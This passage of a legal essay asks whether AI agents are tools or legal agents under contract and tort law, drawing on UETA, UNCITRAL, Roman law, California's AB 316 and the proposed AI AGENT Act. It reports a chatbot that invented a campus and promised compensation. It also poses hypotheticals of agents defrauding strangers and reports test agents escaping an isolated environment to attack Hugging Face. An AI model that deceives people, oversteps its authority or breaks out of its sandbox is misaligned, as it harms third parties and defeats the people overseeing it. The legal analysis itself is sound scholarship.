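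In China, a user named Liang relied partly on a chatbot's promise. Sixth Tone reports that the chatbot invented a university campus in June 2025 and insisted that it existed. According to City News Service, the chatbot also offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and Gowling WLG notes that the judgment is final because nobody appealed.

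The court reasoned that AI has no legal status and so cannot make a binding declaration of intent. Under the tool rule, that alone cannot explain the result, since Automaker's ordering computer has no legal status either and its orders still bind Automaker. The court's other reason, that the developer had not authorized the system to express intent on its behalf, explains the result better. The result would be much the same under UETA's comment, which looks to what the developer had programmed and used the chatbot to do, because answering questions about universities is very different from offering compensation. But a company that deploys a chatbot to negotiate prices could try to escape an unwelcome deal by arguing that it had not authorized the chatbot to make it. UNCITRAL rejected the comparison with a sales agent to prevent this argument.

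## Do these rules fit AI systems that act autonomously?

UETA's drafters expected that the tool rule might not fit future software. In their comment on § 2(6), which defines an electronic agent, they explain that the Act assumes programs work only within their preset programming. As Seng and Tan (2021) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, the drafters then predict that AI may produce programs able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically", because they learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions. UNCITRAL's secretariat expressed the same reservation in paragraph 211 of its note on the UN Convention.

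That prediction has largely come true. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes AI agents built on foundation models, which developers train on much of the internet's text and then adapt to many uses. These agents increasingly form and carry out complex plans whose steps no programmer wrote.

UETA's comment lets courts interpret "electronic agent" to recognize the new capabilities. A court could easily hold that a program that learns is still an electronic agent, since the definition requires only that the program act without human review. But the comment doesn't suggest that courts may treat the program as a person, which § 2(12) defines separately. It also doesn't explain how a user's intention can come from "the programing and use of the machine" when nobody programmed the behavior.

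### Who controls the AI agent?

A company that deploys an AI agent has usually not trained the model and may give it only a sentence or two of instructions. Kolt's example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are off limits, when the AI agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other AI agents. If the AI agent rents a warehouse for a year, the law has to find an intention to rent in a user who never considered it. Kolt adds that the usual ways of controlling a human agent (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on software that makes very fast decisions nobody can interpret.

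The developer has some of the control that the user lacks. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because their influence on what an AI agent does is persistent and extensive but incomplete, even while the agent supposedly acts for the user. Lee argues that agency law lacks adequate rules for such a party and should adapt the ones it has. The tool rule has a similar problem because it assumes one user, but the developer also influences what the tool does.

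UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law recognizes that third parties often design and run these systems, but still attributes an action to the person who used the system for that purpose. UETA's comment allows the same result because it mentions use as well as programming. Automaker, too, may well have bought its ordering software from someone else. On this view, the warehouse lease belongs to the user, who set the AI agent to work on a retail business and gave it money to spend. That is enough for the landlord, who needs to know whose contract it is, but it doesn't settle how the user and the developer should share the loss if the lease was a mistake.

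Samir Chopra and Laurence White gave the most detailed argument for treating software as a legal agent in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), which addresses this division of losses. In one of their examples, a buyer on eBay lets the site's software bid up to a maximum. The buyer may enter the wrong maximum, the software may make a contract the buyer would have refused, or the software may malfunction. Chopra and White would make the buyer bear the loss in the first case, but in the other two they would let whoever suffers the loss recover it from eBay, which has the most control. They object that the tool rule makes the buyer primarily liable in all three.

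Seng and Tan reply that eBay is using a tool too. It developed and operates all the software involved, so it is responsible for malfunctions under the tool rule as well. This reasoning works for a marketplace that runs everything, but less well when one company trains the model, another deploys it and a third runs the website where it shops, because nobody operates the whole system. The deployer then has to honor the contract and try to recover its loss from the developer, often under terms that the developer wrote.

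### A careful company and a $50,000 loss

The tool rule's leniency in tort matters most when the user has been careful. Suppose a property company uses an AI agent to run the heating and water in its building. The company chose a well-tested product, tried it for a month, limited what the agent could do and had an employee check the agent's records every day. One night the agent misinterprets a pressure reading and opens a valve, and the water ruins $50,000 of stock in the shop next door. The shop has no contract with the property company or the software's provider.

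The tool rule treats the company as having opened the valve, but that doesn't make the company careless. Seng and Tan would hold it liable if it failed to take care in "selecting, testing, operating and monitoring" the software, but it did all four properly. The shop can still sue the provider, but it must prove that the provider was careless or that the product was defective. If it can't, the shop bears the $50,000 loss itself.

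If a human caretaker had carelessly opened the valve while at work, the company would owe the shop $50,000 through vicarious liability, however well it had chosen and supervised the caretaker. By replacing the caretaker with software, the company avoids this liability and saves a salary.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, would close this gap by making deployers liable for the torts of their machines "in the course of deployment". Huberman focuses mainly on machines that act physically, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Because these machines learn, their designers and users may be unable to foresee a particular accident, and a victim may be unable to trace it to anyone's carelessness. In law, the accident then resembles a natural event. Huberman also doubts that existing strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities,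 such as using explosives, would help, because some of these machines are likely to be safer than the people they replace.

Under Huberman's proposal, the property company would pay the $50,000 if a caretaker who misread the gauge in the same way would have been careless. The company could insure against this or try to recover the money from the provider. But if the gauge was broken and any sensible caretaker would have opened the valve, there would be no tort, and the shop would bear the loss whether a person or a machine had opened it.

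### What would it mean for software to be careless?

Ramakrishnan objects to vicarious liability for AI mainly as a rule for developers, but one objection applies equally to deployers. An AI agent sent to buy party supplies might get into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defraud that person. Under vicarious liability, the deployer would probably not be liable, because the agent had strayed so far from its task. This would bring back the frolic exception, which DeMott rejected for software.

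Another objection is that vicarious liability focuses on the wrong party's conduct. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, is told that it is, and is poisoned. If the model made up the answer, a court might call the model negligent. If it took the answer from a bad database that its developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, but the developer could still be at fault. The developer's liability shouldn't depend on this technical difference. The objection is a good reason to keep ordinary negligence claims, but it doesn't rule out vicarious liability alongside them, as Ramakrishnan accepts for a similar example.

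The hardest problem is the standard of care. Ramakrishnan thinks courts could deal with intentional wrongs fairly easily, since a model that hires a hitman is pursuing a goal in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Carelessness is harder because a model may produce a diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could examine. Some scholars would compare the model's error rate with that of human professionals. But if most doctors already use the same model for that diagnosis, they make the same errors, so the model can never fall below the standard.

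Many tasks have no suitable comparison. Ramakrishnan imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and causes a fire. No profession does that job, and it is unclear whether the assistant should be compared with other AI systems that have the same design, the same computing power or the same kind of task.

The flooded shop is an easier case because the AI agent took over a job that people do. A court could ask whether a competent caretaker with the same readings would have opened the valve. Huberman's proposal is therefore easiest to apply where software replaces an identifiable human worker, which is also where the difference in liability seems hardest to justify. It becomes harder to apply as AI agents take on combinations of tasks that no person has done.

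Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has an advantage when the victim loses only money. American negligence law rarely compensates people for a purely financial loss unless they have a contract or some other special relationship with the defendant. If an AI agent is told to keep an online business profitable and lies to cheat a stranger out of $50,000, the developer may owe nothing under current rules, even if it released the model carelessly. The business that deployed the agent may also have a defense, since it didn't know about the lie and fraud generally requires knowledge or recklessness. The stranger might get the money back if the business still has it, but vicarious liability would provide a claim for damages even if the business no longer had the money.

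Ramakrishnan would rather change negligence law, by extending the duty of care to such losses and adding a malfunction rule. Under that rule, if a model behaved much like a criminal, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong. These changes might help the shop against the software's provider. They wouldn't make the careful property company liable, so the shop would still need to find and sue a provider with enough money to pay.

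### Agents without legal personality

The Restatement's capacity argument depends on the premise that an agent must be a person. Roman law worked without that premise. Although slaves were human beings, the law treated them as property that could not own anything or be sued. Yet slaves ran shops and ships, and their contracts could bind their masters. When a master put a slave in charge of a shop, the praetor (the magistrate responsible for civil justice) let customers sue the master over business the slave was appointed to do. When a slave traded with a fund the master had set aside, creditors could generally sue the master up to the value of the fund.

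Chopra and White likewise suggest, in a passage that Seng and Tan quote, that software could have authority to make contracts for its operator "without itself having legal personality". Chopra and White also compare software to children, who can act as agents for adults. Huberman applies the idea to torts and would classify autonomous machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood".

The Roman example shows that a legal system can let a non-person bind a principal, so DeMott's argument describes a choice the common law has made rather than a logical necessity. But the praetor had to create these rules, and Seng and Tan think legislatures would have to do the same for software. They also reject the comparison with children. A child must understand enough to agree to the task. In the Restatement's comment on § 3.05, a child buys things online with a parent's permission, and the computer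 is not the parent's agent "because it is not a person".

Outsiders also probably would not gain from the Roman approach in contract cases. The master's liability often stopped at the limits of the slave's appointment or the value of the fund. If a slave wronged someone, the master could hand over the slave instead of paying damages. The tool rule does not limit a user's liability in these ways. Agent status would bring back arguments about authority, which is why UNCITRAL rejected the comparison with a sales agent. Huberman's version avoids most of this problem because it uses agent status only to make deployers pay for torts.

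### The case for keeping the tool rule

Seng and Tan mainly argue that agent status is unnecessary, because anyone who acts through a tool is acting themselves. In their example, a dog is trained to fetch beer from the local store, and its owner pays later. If the dog goes to the store without being told, the owner still owes for the beer, although no one would call the dog an agent. Courts have long treated machines the same way. An American court held in 1933 that a coin-operated gas meter could complete a sale, and an English court held in 1971 that a car park's ticket machine could make a contract with a driver.

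Chopra and White had argued that the tool approach produced inconsistent results. One of their cases was *Bernstein v. Northwestern National Bank*, in which a Pennsylvania court said that a night depository could not consent to anything on the bank's behalf. Seng and Tan point out that the customer still won. The court found that the bank had taken charge of the bag and was responsible for it. It rejected only the claim that the bank already owed the money as a debt, because that required a further act by the bank. The result depended on the kind of transaction, so the case doesn't show that courts need agency law to deal with machines.

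In tort, Seng and Tan think that victims can prove carelessness more easily than critics suppose. Courts can order companies to disclose how their systems work, victims can use detailed logs to find which part failed, and a judge can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself. Deciding whether software had exceeded its authority would require much the same technical evidence. These points help victims of careless companies but not the flooded shop, because the property company was careful. Defenders of the rules have to accept that result, perhaps on the ground that people who take proper care with ordinary machines aren't usually liable for the harm those machines cause.

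Seng and Tan also deny that surprising behavior shows autonomy. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. People had still set the program's goal. Seng and Tan also classed all existing software as "Weak AI", unable to handle an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including new ones. That description was reasonable in 2021 but is hard to apply to the general-purpose models of 2026. Their legal conclusion doesn't depend on this classification because, like DeMott's, it rests on capacity.

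Desai and Riedl defend the tool rule on engineering grounds. They use agency law to identify problems to avoid, such as disloyalty and actions beyond authority, and look for solutions in software. Online sellers already use application programming interfaces (APIs) to limit which requests they accept from other programs. A seller's API could, for instance, reject an order for more than 500 units. Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to avoid conflicts of interest and to explain their plans so that users can stop a mistake in time. They warn that treating software as a person could shield companies from liability and make them less accountable.

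Their technical solutions are promising for ordinary commerce, where both sides want the transaction to work, but less reassuring when software gets around its limits. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The evaluation organization METR later found that about 700 AI agents had carried out the attack. Under the tool rule, OpenAI is the user, but to recover damages Hugging Face would still need a ground of liability, such as carelessness in running the tests.

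### California's AB 316 and the federal AI AGENT Act

California has put one consequence of the tool rule into a statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

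In California, the property company could not escape liability by arguing that its AI agent had acted on its own. But if the company showed that it had taken reasonable care, the shop would still lose, because AB 316 removes that defense without creating vicarious liability. Courts may also find it hard to separate the barred defense from a permitted one, since a company can still argue that it could not have foreseen what its AI agent would do.

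The federal AI AGENT Act would treat software more like a human agent. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). His June discussion draft (*AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) covers software that a user authorizes to deal with a large online platform. Section 3(g) of the draft requires the software itself to act with the care, skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person". The software must not benefit itself at the user's expense or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.

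These duties closely resemble human agents' duties of care and loyalty under the Restatement. Since software cannot pay a fine, the draft attributes "a pattern or practice of violations" to the provider, which could lose its registration or face penalties from the Federal Trade Commission. This gives software duties without making it a person. The draft doesn't explain how to judge software by the standard of a prudent person, so Ramakrishnan's problem of finding a suitable comparison would arise here too.

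According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the version of the bill introduced in July doesn't address when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs far more than the user expected, the parties would have to rely on existing law. The draft's duties of loyalty and care protect users, so they wouldn't help the flooded shop.

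Another federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, is closer to the tool rule. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee begins with a finding that AI systems are products and has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers.
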